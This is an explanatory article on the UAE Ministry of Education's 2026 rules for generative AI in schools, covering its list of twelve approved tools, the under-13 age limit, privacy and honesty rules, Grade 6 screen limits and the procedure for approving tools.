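# The UAE Ministry of Education's list of 12 AI tools for classrooms (November 2026)

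## The November 2026 list and the schools it concerns

In November 2026 the Ministry of Education of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) named twelve AI tools for use in school classrooms: Canva, ImagineArt, Suno, Lovable, Perplexity, NotebookLM, Manus, Falcon, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Copilot. The list is in a guide to AI in education for parents, which the ministry launched on 26 November with the office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Al Bayan's *"التربية" تطلق دليلاً وطنياً لأولياء الأمور حول الذكاء الاصطناعي في التعليم* (2026) reports the launch, using the text of a release by the state news agency, WAM. *From ChatGPT to Canva* (Ata, 2026), published in Gulf News two days after the launch, gives the full list. Both articles summarise the guide rather than reproduce its text.

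### What the tools have in common

All twelve tools use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request, called a prompt. A prompt might be "Write ten practice questions on fractions, with answers" or "Draw a poster about recycling".

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a language model. Its developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word from the words so far. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right fragment slightly more probable next time. Further training, on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own attempts, turns a program that continues text into one that responds to questions. When a pupil types a prompt, the model calculates how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one,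 adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

That procedure doesn't look anything up. Where thousands of pages agree, as they do that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, the probable continuation is also the true one. But if a pupil asks when a small local school opened, the date may have appeared only once in the model's training data, or not at all. Sentences like "the school opened in September 1987" appeared there many times, so the model can produce a fluent one with a plausible year even if it doesn't have the correct date.

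Developers can reduce this by training a model to admit when it does not know something, and by connecting it to a search engine so that it works from actual web pages. Even then, a model can still guess, misread a page or rely on a bad one. Image and video generators have a similar problem. For example, a diagram of the solar system can look professional and label the wrong planet. This is difficult for schools because the tone of an answer doesn't show whether it is right, and the people best placed to catch a mistake are those who already know the subject, which most pupils don't.

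### Who runs the schools

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. The federal ministry runs the government schools, which teach the national curriculum. Private schools may teach that curriculum or a foreign one.

Most pupils are in private schools. For the 2026-27 school year the ministry expected more than 1.27 million pupils in over 1,180 schools, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE schools to welcome over 1.2 million students for new academic year*. That figure combines government and private schools, so estimating the split requires older numbers. In May 2024 The National (2024) put the government sector at 500 schools and more than 270,000 pupils, mostly Emirati citizens. A year later Middle East AI News' *UAE moves to embed AI learning across entire school system* gave a figure of about 300,000. Subtracting either number from the total leaves roughly a million pupils in private schools,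 a little over three-quarters. The years don't match, so the fraction is approximate, but the government sector would have to be more than twice its reported size to hold a majority. A rule that binds only government schools therefore doesn't cover about three in four pupils.

The ministry's authority over the other three depends on the issue. Some of its decisions apply to both government and private schools. It sets the school calendar for both, most recently in UAE Ministry of Education's *Ministry of Education announces the academic calendar for the next three years* (2026), although Gulf News' *Dubai schools 2026–27* notes that private schools in Sharjah keep their own. Edarabia's *From AI in classrooms to advancing Arabic studies*, reprinted from Khaleej Times, reports that the ministry has also set rules for how private kindergartens must teach Arabic, Islamic education and social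 concepts, whatever curriculum they otherwise follow.

The ministry's teaching plan for 2026-27 covers government schools and private schools that have adopted the national curriculum, according to Ata in *UAE approves new 2026–2027 teaching plan with AI, standardised timetables*. The plan controls what these private schools teach, down to the number of lessons a week. Schools that follow a British or Indian curriculum have different timetables and examinations.

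The private schools also have regulators in their own emirates. Dubai's is the Knowledge and Human Development Authority (KHDA), which counted 387,441 pupils in 227 private schools in 2024-25, according to Dubai Eye's *Dubai private schools record 6% enrolment growth*. Only 4% of pupils, fewer than 15,000, followed the ministry's curriculum the year before, according to KHDA figures published by SchoolsCompared. British schools had 36% of enrolment, Indian schools 26%, American schools 15% and International Baccalaureate schools 7%. Abu Dhabi's regulator is the Department of Education and Knowledge (ADEK), which has its own AI teaching scheme.

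Schools in the UAE follow many curricula and don't all number their school years the same way. The ministry uses American-style grades, grouped into three "cycles". British schools use years and start a year earlier, so a six-year-old is in Grade 1 or Year 2. Grade 7 therefore corresponds to Year 8, and Year 7 to Grade 6.

| Stage | Grade | British equivalent | Usual age at the start of the year |
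|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | KG1 and KG2 | Foundation Stage 2 and Year 1 | 4 to 5 |
| Cycle 1 | Grades 1 to 4 | Years 2 to 5 | 6 to 9 |
| Cycle 2 | Grades 5 to 8 | Years 6 to 9 | 10 to 13 |
| Cycle 3 | Grades 9 to 12 | Years 10 to 13 | 14 to 17 |

A pupil's age at the start of the school year is normally the grade plus five. A Grade 7 pupil therefore starts at twelve and turns thirteen during the year, which matters for any tool with a minimum age of thirteen. From 2026-27, new entrants to kindergarten and Grade 1 in schools that open in August or September must reach the required age by 31 December instead of 31 August, so some children will begin Grade 1 while they are still five.

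### AI as a school subject

Schools in the UAE were already teaching pupils about AI when the list came out. In May 2025 the ministry announced that government schools would teach AI as a subject from kindergarten to Grade 12, starting in the 2025-26 school year. Al Amiri told the news site Semafor that some private schools would also take part, bringing the total to as many as 400,000 pupils, and that about 20 lessons were planned for each grade. In Semafor's *Why the UAE has mandated AI learning in schools*, the minister also stressed that the curriculum was not final and that pupils' progress would be evaluated every year.

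AI did not get extra hours. Rasheed's *UAE schools to introduce AI curriculum in new academic year* reported that schools taught it within an existing course, "Computing, Creative Design and Innovation", with the same computing teachers. Pupils in Cycles 1 and 2 were to have one AI class every two weeks, and pupils in Cycle 3 one a week. A class every two weeks comes to slightly under 20 in a school year, so the minister's figure fits Cycles 1 and 2. Pupils in Cycle 3 should get nearly double.

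The curriculum has seven strands, which WAM's release on the parents' guide gives as follows:

1. The fundamentals of AI.
2. Data, algorithms and machine learning (machine learning means that software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them).
3. The use of AI tools.
4. Ethics and fairness.
5. Applications in society and in different sectors.
6. Innovation and project design.
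7. Policies and responsibility.

Ethics was to make up a quarter of the subject, according to Al Amiri. Kindergarten children learn about technology through pictures and stories, Cycle 1 pupils learn the basics of how machines work, and Cycle 2 pupils design and train simple models. Cycle 3 pupils learn prompt engineering, which means wording a prompt so that the tool returns something useful. This topic is the most directly connected to the list of twelve tools, because pupils need an AI tool to practise it, whereas a teacher can explain an algorithm with paper and scissors.

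Teachers assess the subject through projects, practical activities and set assessments, according to the parents' guide as reported in Al Bayan's *7 مرتكزات لتعزيز ثقافة الذكاء الاصطناعي داخل الأسرة* (2026).

The ministry had trained more than 1,000 teachers for the AI curriculum by August 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE deploys 1,000 school teachers for AI curriculum*. That is about two teachers for each of the roughly 500 government schools, with about 300 pupils per teacher. This is workable at one class a fortnight, but it means most of the staff who might use one of the twelve tools in a science or Arabic lesson have not had this training.

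For 2026-27 the ministry fully merged the AI curriculum and the computing course under the title "Artificial Intelligence and Technology". In *UAE approves school curriculum changes for 2026-27*, Rasheed (2026) wrote that the merger covers all three cycles and sets a new order of priority for the content.

#### Compulsory until when?

Reports differ on whether AI is compulsory in Grades 11 and 12. In May 2025 Al Amir, in *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI as mandatory subject in UAE schools*, described the subject as running through Grade 12, and the Khaleej Times review of 2025 also called it compulsory from kindergarten to Grade 12. According to Al Bayan's report of 28 November 2026, the parents' guide makes the curriculum compulsory only up to Grade 10. Pupils in Grades 11 and 12 study it if they choose Artificial Intelligence and Technology as a subject.

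These can be reconciled if the early coverage overstated the rule or if the rule changed between the first year and the second. WAM's announcement, in Aletihad's *Ministry of Education introduces AI curriculum in public schools* (2025), used the words "official subject", but an official subject can be optional. The elective in the guide has the title that the ministry adopted for 2026-27, so the guide must describe the second year's arrangements, whether or not these differed from the first year's.

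Neither explanation is fully satisfactory. In August 2026 Rasheed also reported that the ministry had discontinued optional subjects in Grade 11 and cut the number of elective combinations in Grade 12, so it is unclear what options a Grade 11 pupil would have. No published account resolves this. For 2026-27, the guide deserves more weight because it is the ministry's own document and the most recent. It remains unclear whether Grades 11 and 12 had to take the subject in 2025-26.

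#### The extension to private schools

On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved an AI curriculum for all government and private schools in the country (Paul, 2026, *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*). The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, reports "positive results" from a pilot and an evaluation in government schools. It gives no figures, so there is no way to tell what the pupils learned or how anyone measured it. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a mechanism for offering the curriculum to education ministries abroad.

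On paper, this is a much larger step than the one in 2025 because it includes the roughly one million pupils in private schools. But the Cabinet gave no starting date for those schools in its statement, and it did not explain whether a British or Indian school must teach the ministry's lessons as they stand or may cover the same material in its own way. Those are very different demands for a school whose timetable is largely set by an examination board abroad.

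The statement also gives a target of 22,000 for a programme to train teachers and other educators to use AI in teaching, assessment, curriculum analysis and lesson planning. This programme is separate from the AI subject, which 1,000 teachers teach. It is more relevant to the twelve tools than the subject is, because a history teacher might use Gemini or Copilot for these tasks. In September the 22,000 was still a target, and the Cabinet did not report how many people had completed the training.

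Two weeks after the Cabinet meeting, ADEK said it was continuing to strengthen Abu Dhabi's own AI teaching initiative, which covers more than 170 private schools from kindergarten to Grade 12, according to Emarat Al Youm's *"التعليم والمعرفة" تعزز تعليم الذكاء الاصطناعي في 170 مدرسة خاصة* (2026). Younger children learn logic and critical thinking through screen-free play. Older pupils learn to use AI tools and judge their output, then to build solutions with them, and by Grade 12 they are supposed to be able to design AI systems themselves. ADEK also sets limits meant to keep pupils from relying on AI too much. These schools therefore have a local AI programme and a federal AI curriculum on the way, and the Cabinet's statement does not explain how to combine the two.

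## February 2026: the rules for generative AI in classrooms and the first approved platforms

The ministry set its rules for generative AI in classrooms in February 2026, nine months before it named the twelve tools. The rules are in a guide to safe and responsible use, and an annex names the first platforms the ministry approved. Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026) covered the guide on 14 February. Journalists paraphrased the guide closely but quoted little of it, so the exact wording of a few rules, including the one on age, is uncertain.

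Until then, pupils had a general warning from the ministry and any rules their own school had written. In March 2025 the ministry told pupils and parents that it strictly prohibited copying AI answers into projects, according to Gulf Today's *UAE warns students against copying AI generated answers in educational projects* (2025), but it also described responsible use as good for learning. Some private schools had more detailed rules. GEMS Winchester School Dubai's *AI Guidance for Students* (2025), which the school's leadership approved that April, has sections on prohibited use, academic integrity, privacy, teacher oversight and the consequences of misuse.

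### What the ministry forbids

Platinumlist's explainer for parents, *UAE bans use of generative AI in schools for students under 13*, puts the number of rules at 25. Ata's *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools* and Communicate's *UAE Bans AI Use for Students Under 13 in Schools* together describe about 25, if one counts each ban separately.

Several of the rules concern academic honesty. Pupils may not use generative AI in formal exams or assessments, hand in its output as their own work without disclosure or approval, copy or reword that output without understanding it, rely on it to do a whole task, or help someone else cheat with it. The ministry gives authenticity as the reason. Teachers mark essays to find out what pupils can do, and they can't learn that from an essay written by a chatbot.

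The ban on AI in exams most likely covers only tests that pupils sit under exam conditions, leaving projects under the disclosure rule. The UAE Ministry of Education's *Student Assessment Policy Guide 2025-2026* treats continuous and project-based work as assessment, alongside centralised tests. If the ban covered all of that, pupils could never use AI in a graded project, and teachers would struggle to assess the AI subject itself, which they mark partly on projects. The ministry would also have had little reason to write a separate rule on disclosing AI use in assignments and projects.

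The ministry also forbids anyone from using the tools to create or share material that contradicts the country's religious, cultural or national values, violent or indecent images, hate speech, false rumours, or anything that encourages self-harm, drug use, bullying or crime. Content with no clear educational purpose is forbidden too. These rules make the user responsible, which is sensible because the same chatbot may produce a geography quiz or a cruel poem about a classmate, depending on the prompt. The rules work less well when the subject of a lesson is itself disturbing. A Grade 11 pupil who wants a poster about the bombing of Hiroshima has an obvious educational purpose but will probably end up with a disturbing image. Neither Ata nor Communicate mentions an exception for such cases, so the teacher would have to decide.

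The privacy rules are broad and easy to break by accident. Nobody may enter personal data about pupils, teachers or parents into an AI system, and Ata's list of personal data includes names, photographs, audio and video recordings, identity details and contact information. The well-known chatbots run on their developers' computers, so whatever a pupil types or uploads leaves the school, which has no sure way of getting it back. A pupil who uploads an essay for feedback with a name at the top has broken the rule, and so has a teacher who pastes in a list of names and marks and asks for a comment on each child.

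Anyone who uses AI to record or transcribe a lesson needs explicit consent from everyone involved, including the teacher, so one refusal is enough to prevent it. The ministry also bans opening confidential school documents without approval, spreading sensitive information about other people, and circulating copyrighted material without the owner's permission.

The ministry bans deepfakes along with impersonation. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that software has made or altered so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. In a school, the likely victim is a classmate or a teacher, and a few photographs from social media may be enough to make a deepfake.

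The last group of rules covers access. Only authorised platforms may be used in classrooms, and nobody may open outside accounts for pupils without permission, particularly if the accounts require personal data. The ministry also forbids bypassing a school's firewall, including with a virtual private network (VPN). A firewall checks which sites devices on the school's network are trying to reach and blocks the forbidden ones. A VPN encrypts the traffic and sends it through another server, so the firewall can detect the connection to that server but can't identify the site being visited.

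Approving platforms would mean little without this rule, but it only works on the school's own network, and a phone using mobile data bypasses the firewall. Schools have had a phone ban since August 2025, as Platinumlist notes, but that helps only during the school day. In the first week of the 2026-27 school year, school leaders, teachers and education technology specialists told Emarat Al Youm that blocking alone could not control generative AI when pupils could reach so many tools from their own devices and networks. They wanted schools to manage how pupils use the tools instead of relying on a ban.

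### Teachers' duties and penalties

Teachers must directly supervise pupils' use of AI. According to Communicate, pupils may not use AI in a lesson without clear guidance or rely solely on output that a teacher has not reviewed. Before bringing AI material into class, teachers must check that it is accurate, suits the pupils' age and matches approved educational objectives. Pupils must also check any AI material they use.

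This duty takes back part of the time that the tools save. A chatbot can write a worksheet of twenty questions in under a minute, but someone must then work through the twenty answers, and a tired teacher has a strong incentive to skim them. The duty also applies to teachers of every subject, including those the ministry did not train for the AI curriculum.

The ministry handles violations under its existing Student Conduct Management Regulations and other approved guidelines. Neither Communicate nor Ata gives a penalty for any particular breach, so it is unclear whether submitting an undisclosed chatbot essay is as serious as cheating in an exam, or whether a pupil who uses a VPN to reach an unapproved chatbot has committed one offence or two. The conduct regulations for pupils presumably don't apply to teachers, so a teacher who uploaded a class's data would have to be dealt with under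 a different rule.

### The age limit

The ministry bars pupils under 13 from using generative AI. According to Ata, the ministry wants to protect younger pupils from possible harm to their learning or behaviour, and to keep early schooling based on interaction, creativity and skills that children develop by themselves.

The UN's education agency, UNESCO, had already asked governments to set age limits for generative AI in education, according to UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools*. Thirteen is also a threshold in the UAE's new child digital safety law. The Week's *The UAE’s AI child-safety push* (2026) discusses the law and the school rules together, since the law came into force only a month before the guide. According to lawyers at Pinsent Masons, the law bans collecting or publishing data on children under 13 unless certain conditions are met, with exemptions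 for health and education. The matching ages may be deliberate, but the ministry's reasons, as Ata reports them, concern learning and behaviour, not data.

Reports agree that the ban covers pupils under 13 but differ on the school grade. Ata writes that it covers pupils under 13 "or those enrolled in grades below Year 7". Platinumlist and GDN Online, which cites the Arabic newspaper Emarat Al Youm, say it applies below Grade 7. A third version, below Grade 6, has also circulated. Communicate gives only the age.

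Grade 7 is very probably right, because pupils turn thirteen during that grade, which matches the age limit. British Year 7 is equivalent to Grade 6, a year too early for the age rule. The Arabic term for Grade 7 literally means "the seventh class", which an English-language reporter could easily translate as "Year 7". A reader who took that to mean the British year would convert it to Grade 6, which would explain the third version.

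The disagreement makes no difference for most children, because the age limit applies whatever their grade. The grade matters mainly for pupils who are older than their classmates, such as a thirteen-year-old still in Grade 6, who is old enough but in too low a grade. Parents at a British school could wrongly read "below Year 7" as permission for a child in Year 7, who is normally eleven at the start of the year.

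| Grade | British equivalent | Usual age during the year | Under a limit of age 13 and Grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 | Year 7 | 11, turning 12 | No use |
| Grade 7 | Year 8 | 12, turning 13 | No use until the 13th birthday |
| Grade 8 | Year 9 | 13, turning 14 | Use allowed, subject to the other rules |

Grade 7 is awkward because the school year begins at the end of August, and only about half the class will have turned thirteen by the end of February. If a teacher plans a lesson with Gemini that week, only those pupils may take part. None of the reports covers whether the teacher should split the class, run the tool on the board for everyone, or wait until Grade 8. Waiting is the simplest way to comply, but it would mean that whole classes couldn't start using the tool until Grade 8.

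The ministry still used the age of thirteen in November 2026, but as a recommendation, according to the headline of Al-Ittihad's *«التربية والتعليم» توصي باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي من سن 13 عاماً* (2026). Recommending generative AI from thirteen is weaker than banning it before that age, though a headline is thin evidence that the ministry has changed the rule.

### When AI text may go into homework

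GDN Online reports that pupils may submit "approved" AI-generated text as coursework if they show a thorough understanding of it, verify the information and cite it. This applies only to pupils who are old enough, but it is more permissive than the flat warning of March 2025.

The sources leave it unclear whether a pupil who uses AI must both disclose it and get the teacher's approval. Ata and Communicate both describe the offence as presenting AI work as one's own "without disclosure or prior teacher approval". That could mean that either one is enough, so a pupil who admits to using ChatGPT needs no permission. Platinumlist describes the pupil as both telling the teacher and getting approval, and GDN Online's use of "approved" also suggests that approval is required. It is safest for a pupil to assume that the work must be disclosed, permitted and understood.

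Suppose a Grade 9 science teacher asks the class to write a page on how desalination works and allows them to use Gemini for a first draft. A fourteen-year-old asks Gemini to explain reverse osmosis, checks the explanation against the textbook and corrects a wrong figure. She marks the two paragraphs that came mostly from Gemini and cites the textbook. The next day the teacher asks her why the process needs high pressure, and she can explain it. Her homework passes, even though Gemini wrote much of the text.

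Using AI in a way that breaks the rules takes less effort. In October 2026 Al Bayan described pupils who upload a photograph of a textbook page to an AI application and have their homework done within minutes. A pupil who copies out the result and hands it in has no permission, has not disclosed using AI and may not have read the question. Rewording the answer doesn't help, because the ministry also bans rephrasing without understanding. A note saying "I used ChatGPT" would not make the work acceptable if the pupil could not explain the answer.

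Disclosure depends on the pupil's honesty, but a teacher can test understanding by asking two questions at the start of the next lesson. This works better the more often teachers do it, but it takes up lesson time. *UAE issues AI guidelines for school assignments and projects* (Halawa, 2026) covers the further homework advice that the ministry issued in November.

The rule against unsupervised use also seems to conflict with letting pupils use AI for homework. The rules would be consistent if supervision meant the teacher's permission beforehand and review afterwards, or if the supervision rule covered only the classroom, as the guide's title suggests. The press reports don't settle which one the ministry meant.

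### The first approved platforms

The annex approved OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Ata's *Which AI tools can students use in UAE schools?*, which relies on Emarat Al Youm. SceneNow's *Four AI Platforms Approved for Use in UAE Schools* lists the same four. All are chatbots or assistants that run on language models, and all were also on the November list of twelve tools.

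Ata reports that the ministry chose them because they are among the best-known tools in the field and are very good at understanding and producing ordinary language. The ministry expects them to help pupils with research, analysis and problem-solving, and to help teachers design more interactive and personal lessons. It also wants to keep up with the technology and prepare pupils for a digital future.

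These reasons for wanting a chatbot in school would also apply to several other chatbots, and being widely known doesn't make a tool safe for a thirteen-year-old. Ata and SceneNow mention no tests of how the four tools handle a child's data, how often they make mistakes in Arabic or how they respond to a pupil in distress. The ministry may have run such tests without publishing them. Judging by the published reasons, though, approval in February meant that the ministry considered these tools useful and was willing to have schools use them under its rules.

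Users are responsible for meeting most of the conditions. Schools and teachers must have a person review the output rather than depend on it alone. Pupils must verify information, cite sources where appropriate and follow the rules on academic integrity. The ministry promised to update the guidance regularly.

Khaleej Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini in UAE classrooms* (2026), published on 25 February, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Leonardo AI and Gizmo AI "among the platforms approved for supervised student use". Leonardo AI, which generates images, and Gizmo AI, which turns study material into quizzes and flashcards, are not among the four tools reported to be in the annex. The newspaper does not attribute its list to the annex or any other source, and it omits Copilot, which every report on the annex includes. The sentence before the list is about what many private schools allow, so the most likely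 explanation is that the two extra names came from schools.

The annex certainly listed four tools and may have listed more, though there is no good evidence that it did. Ata writes that it identifies "a number of tools" and then describes four that are based on language models, so the others could be of a different kind, such as the image generator Leonardo AI. Neither Leonardo AI nor Gizmo AI is on the November list.

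Because unapproved platforms were banned, every other generative AI tool was off limits in class in February if the annex was a complete list, but schools could approve more themselves if it was a set of examples. The ministry later settled the question for government schools by limiting them to an authorised list for 2026-27, tbreak reports.

### How schools applied the rules

The schools in the Khaleej Times article acted as though they were free to choose their own AI platforms. Jamie Efford, principal of Dubai Schools Al Khawaneej, told the newspaper that KHDA had issued no approved list of AI platforms, so the school reviewed each one itself before introducing it. Staff used Copilot for planning and feedback. Older primary pupils were trying MagicSchool AI, a platform made for schools, in structured sessions. The school did not allow unsupervised access to public generative AI tools.

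That policy is careful, but it still seems to break the ministry's rules in two ways, because MagicSchool AI was not among the four approved platforms and older primary pupils are under thirteen. The school may have thought that a teacher-led session did not count as use by the pupils, or that the ministry's guide did not bind a Dubai school outside the government system. Efford mentioned only KHDA, and the press reports on the guide refer to "schools" without distinguishing between government and private ones.

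Dubai British School in Jumeirah Park reserved ChatGPT for staff, although the ministry had approved it for pupils. The school was looser than the ministry on other tools. According to Brendon Owens, who runs digital learning there, it also used Canva for Education, MagicSchool AI and Copilot inside its own Microsoft 365 system, and a teacher led any use by pupils. Canva did not appear on a ministry list until November.

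At Woodlem British School in Ajman, the principal, Natalia Svetenok, allowed selected education versions of AI platforms that comply with UAE data protection law, and only through school-managed accounts. Staff and pupils entered no personal pupil data into open systems. In primary classes a teacher always operated the tools, and the youngest children did not use them on their own. Of the schools in the article, Woodlem had the practices closest to the ministry's privacy rules, whether or not it based them on those rules.

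Springdales School Dubai emphasised how staff use AI. Its principal, David Jones, described teachers using it to plan lessons and analyse assessments faster, which left them more time for pupils. The personal-data rule applies to analysing assessments, so the teachers would have to remove names first, a step Jones did not discuss.

None of these is a government school, so the article doesn't show how the ministry's own schools applied its guide. Jones spoke only about teachers' use. The other three schools also described use by pupils, and all kept an adult between young children and the tools and preferred school systems to open websites. They differed on which tools to allow, the one matter on which an official list would have helped. Abigael (2026) reported in *Dubai schools to receive new rules on AI use for children next year* that KHDA was still working on its own guidance in October.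 Dubai's private schools can expect it in 2027.

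## August to October 2026: fewer screens and a ban on unapproved tools in government schools

At the start of the 2026-27 school year, the ministry reduced the use of devices in some lessons while expanding the teaching of AI. On 26 August, five days before schools reopened, it announced that Grade 6 pupils in government schools would stop using screens in four subjects. A week later the Cabinet approved the AI curriculum for private schools as well. On 5 September Al-Ittihad reported that the ministry had banned unapproved digital tools from government schools.

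These policies conflict less than they seem to. Pupils can use printed cards to learn how a machine sorts pictures of cats and dogs. *More AI and less screen time* (Abigael and Grassi, 2026) describes AI lessons based on play, discussion and critical thinking, in which teachers try to avoid relying more on devices. The ministry also wants teachers to become better at using AI, and at the August briefing it announced a National AI Capacity-Building Programme, which it designed with Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University.

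### Back to paper in Grade 6

The screen limits come from the project "Regulating the Use of Digital Tools in Education". The ministry extended it to all Grade 6 pupils in government schools, according to Aletihad's *Ministry of Education announces readiness of education system for 2026-2027 academic year* (2026). Ibrahim (2026), in *«التربية» توسّع تنظيم استخدام الأدوات الرقمية إلى 21 ألف طالب*, puts their number at 21,000, about one in sixty pupils in the country. In Arabic, English, mathematics and science, they now use books, notebooks and pens. They still use devices in computer science and AI lessons, as Saseendran reports in *No homework, less screen time*.

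Younger pupils already had a stricter rule. In The National's *No homework for young pupils* (2026), education minister Sarah Al Amiri said children from kindergarten to Grade 4 in government schools used no devices in class except when learning to use digital tools. "Now we are looking at middle school," she added.

Al Amiri said officials had seen signs that made them look more closely at how devices affect writing, reading, language development, concentration and the connection between thinking and writing (Al Qaydi, 2026, *UAE schools to limit device use in core subjects*). That last concern applies even more to chatbots than to laptops, because a pupil who asks ChatGPT for an essay no longer has to decide what comes next. But Al Amiri was explaining a policy on devices, and she said it was not a step away from technology. Schools will keep using tablets and computers where they have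 a genuine educational purpose.

The ministry based the change on a study of about 2,500 pupils in nine government schools during the previous school year. The study compared classes that used digital tools with classes that used paper. According to Ibrahim, it measured attainment, basic skills, classroom behaviour and concentration, and creative and higher-level thinking. In the preliminary results, pupils in the paper classes did clearly better academically, particularly in mathematics, science and Arabic. They also behaved better and were more focused.

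The most impressive result is hard to interpret. Al Amiri told The National that pupils' "retention nearly doubled" in classes without devices, which suggests they remembered almost twice as much. According to Saseendran, attainment nearly doubled, and only among "borderline" pupils, whom the ministry most wants to help catch up. Neither article gives the underlying numbers. If 10% of borderline pupils passed a test in the digital classes and 19% passed in the paper classes, the pass rate nearly doubled, but about four in five still failed. A rise from 45% to 85% would also be a near-doubling, but far more important.

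None of the reports covers how the ministry chose the classes that gave up devices. If it picked calmer classes or keener teachers, those pupils might have done better anyway. English is one of the four subjects in which pupils now work on paper, but it is not among those the ministry singled out for improvement.

Even if the results hold up, they concern devices in general. Pupils can use a laptop for games and messages as well as textbooks and chatbots, and any of these might explain the difference. The study is a reason to be careful about having laptops open in every lesson, but it can't show whether half an hour with Gemini would help a class of fifteen-year-olds.

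### Laptops stay at home

Two weeks into the term, government schools went further and told parents that Grade 6 pupils had to leave their laptops at home from Monday 14 September until the end of the school year. Emarat Al Youm, which saw one of the circulars, reports that schools were following a ministry guide to reducing the use of digital tools in learning. The guide applies to Grade 6 across the country, in both the general and advanced tracks.

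Pupils may still use their laptops at home when a subject requires it, for example to open a learning platform or finish a task. A mathematics teacher can set online exercises, but pupils must do them after school. Al Bayan reports that the schools asked parents to keep home use within these limits. This is hard for parents who get home in the evening and can't easily tell whether their child has been doing schoolwork or playing games.

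It is also unclear what Grade 6 pupils use in their AI lessons. The ministry said in August that devices would remain in those lessons, but in September pupils had to leave their own laptops at home. Schools with a computer room can use it, and the others can teach without screens. Either should be manageable, since Grade 6 has only about one AI class every two weeks.

Al Bayan reported that government schools began handing out ministry laptops to pupils in Grades 5 and 9 later in September. Those are the first grades of Cycles 2 and 3, so the ministry may intend each laptop to last for a whole cycle. If the Grade 6 rule continues, Grade 5 pupils who received laptops this September will have to leave them at home next year. None of the reports explains why Grade 5 has no limit when the grades on either side of it do.

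The table combines the device rules for government schools with the age limit that the ministry set for generative AI in February.

| Grade | Devices in class, 2026-27 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to Grade 4 | Only in lessons on using digital tools | No |
| Grade 5 | No new limit reported | No |
| Grade 6 | None in Arabic, English, mathematics and science; own laptop stays at home | No |
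| Grade 7 | No new limit reported | From the 13th birthday |
| Grades 8 to 12 | No new limit reported | Yes, subject to the other rules |

So far, the national device limits affect only pupils who are too young to use generative AI under the February rules. This would change if the ministry extended the limits to the rest of middle school, which Al Amiri's remark suggests it is considering. A Grade 8 English class without laptops could not ask ChatGPT for comments on a draft, even if the ministry had approved ChatGPT.

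By late September, some schools had set their own limits, asking pupils to bring laptops only for the days and lessons that needed them, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *4 أيام بلا «لابتوب».. مدارس تقلّص وقت الشاشة لاستعادة تركيز الطلبة*. The headline refers to four days without a laptop.

### The ban on unapproved tools

The ban applies to every grade in government schools. Schools may use only tools that the ministry has formally approved or put on its authorised list. No person or organisation may use an unapproved general or free digital learning tool there, Al-Ittihad reported, so a company that visits a school to run a coding workshop presumably can't bring its own unapproved app.

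The technology site tbreak gives a more detailed account, drawn from a Gulf News article based on Al-Ittihad's report. The site stresses that a tool is not approved just because it is free.

There are good reasons to be strict about free tools. When a school buys software, someone other than the teacher usually has to approve the payment and can read the contract. A free app may need only an email address, so a teacher can have thirty pupils using it before anyone else in the school has heard of it. The developer still has to make money, and may do so through advertising or by collecting pupils' data.

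#### How a tool gets approved

tbreak describes a procedure with four steps:

1. A teacher who wants to use a new tool submits it to the ministry before using it in class.
2. The ministry's Curriculum and Assessment Sector and its Technical Operations Department evaluate the tool.
3. If the ministry approves it, schools may use it. Until then, teachers must keep it out of lessons.
4. If a tool raises a safety or privacy concern, shows inappropriate material or breaks ministry rules, the teacher reports it to the school's coordinator, technical support or administration. School leaders then direct classes to approved alternatives.

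The ministry checks whether the tool fits the national curriculum, keeps children safe and protects their data. The tool must work on different devices, support Arabic and English, and be accessible to "students of determination", the UAE's term for pupils with disabilities or special needs. The ministry also considers whether the tool encourages active learning, creativity, problem-solving and collaboration, and whether schools can get training and continuing technical support. Judging by their names, the Curriculum and Assessment Sector probably handles the educational questions and the Technical Operations Department the technical ones, but tbreak does not divide the criteria between them.

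Suppose a Grade 10 biology teacher finds a free app that turns her notes into quizzes. She has to submit it for approval before using it in class, and teach the topic some other way while she waits. tbreak mentions no deadline for a decision. A week's wait would barely affect her teaching, but if the decision took a whole term, she would have finished the topic long before she got an answer, and other teachers might stop submitting tools or use them without telling anyone.

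The procedure suits a mathematics game better than a chatbot. A reviewer can play every level of the game and see what pupils will see, but cannot read everything a chatbot might write, because its answers depend on the prompt and can vary even when the prompt is the same. The developer may also replace the underlying model a month after the ministry approves the chatbot. A reviewer can check in a minute that a menu is available in Arabic, but finding out whether a chatbot explains Arabic grammar correctly takes many test questions and someone who knows the answers.

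Reviewers can still test a chatbot on a sample of prompts, including ones about self-harm or requests for a finished essay, and repeat the test when the model changes. tbreak mentions no repeat testing. The only later check it describes is the teacher's report, which is less reliable for catching a wrong date in one pupil's answer than an obscene picture the whole class can see.

#### Is the authorised list public?

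No public copy of the authorised list has been found, and neither Al-Ittihad's summary nor tbreak's article reproduces it. The ministry may share it with schools through an internal system, but outsiders can't check whether it names any generative AI tools. tbreak advises parents and teachers to treat the list as the live source, but they can do so only if they have access to it.

The four chatbots that the ministry approved in February (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude) are probably still allowed even if the list leaves them out, because the September rule permits tools that the ministry has formally approved as well as tools on the list. Other generative AI tools had no such approval in September, so a government school that wanted to use MagicSchool AI, as some private schools in Dubai did, would have needed to find it on the list or submit it for evaluation.

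### Private schools that follow the ministry's curriculum

The September reports describe a ban for government schools only, but some private schools that teach the ministry's curriculum also use a short list of AI tools. In *4 منصات ذكاء اصطناعي للتعلّم والتدريس في مدارس خاصة*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that administrators of these schools in several emirates told Emarat Al Youm they had adopted four generative AI platforms for teaching and learning in class. The ministry approved the same four in February.

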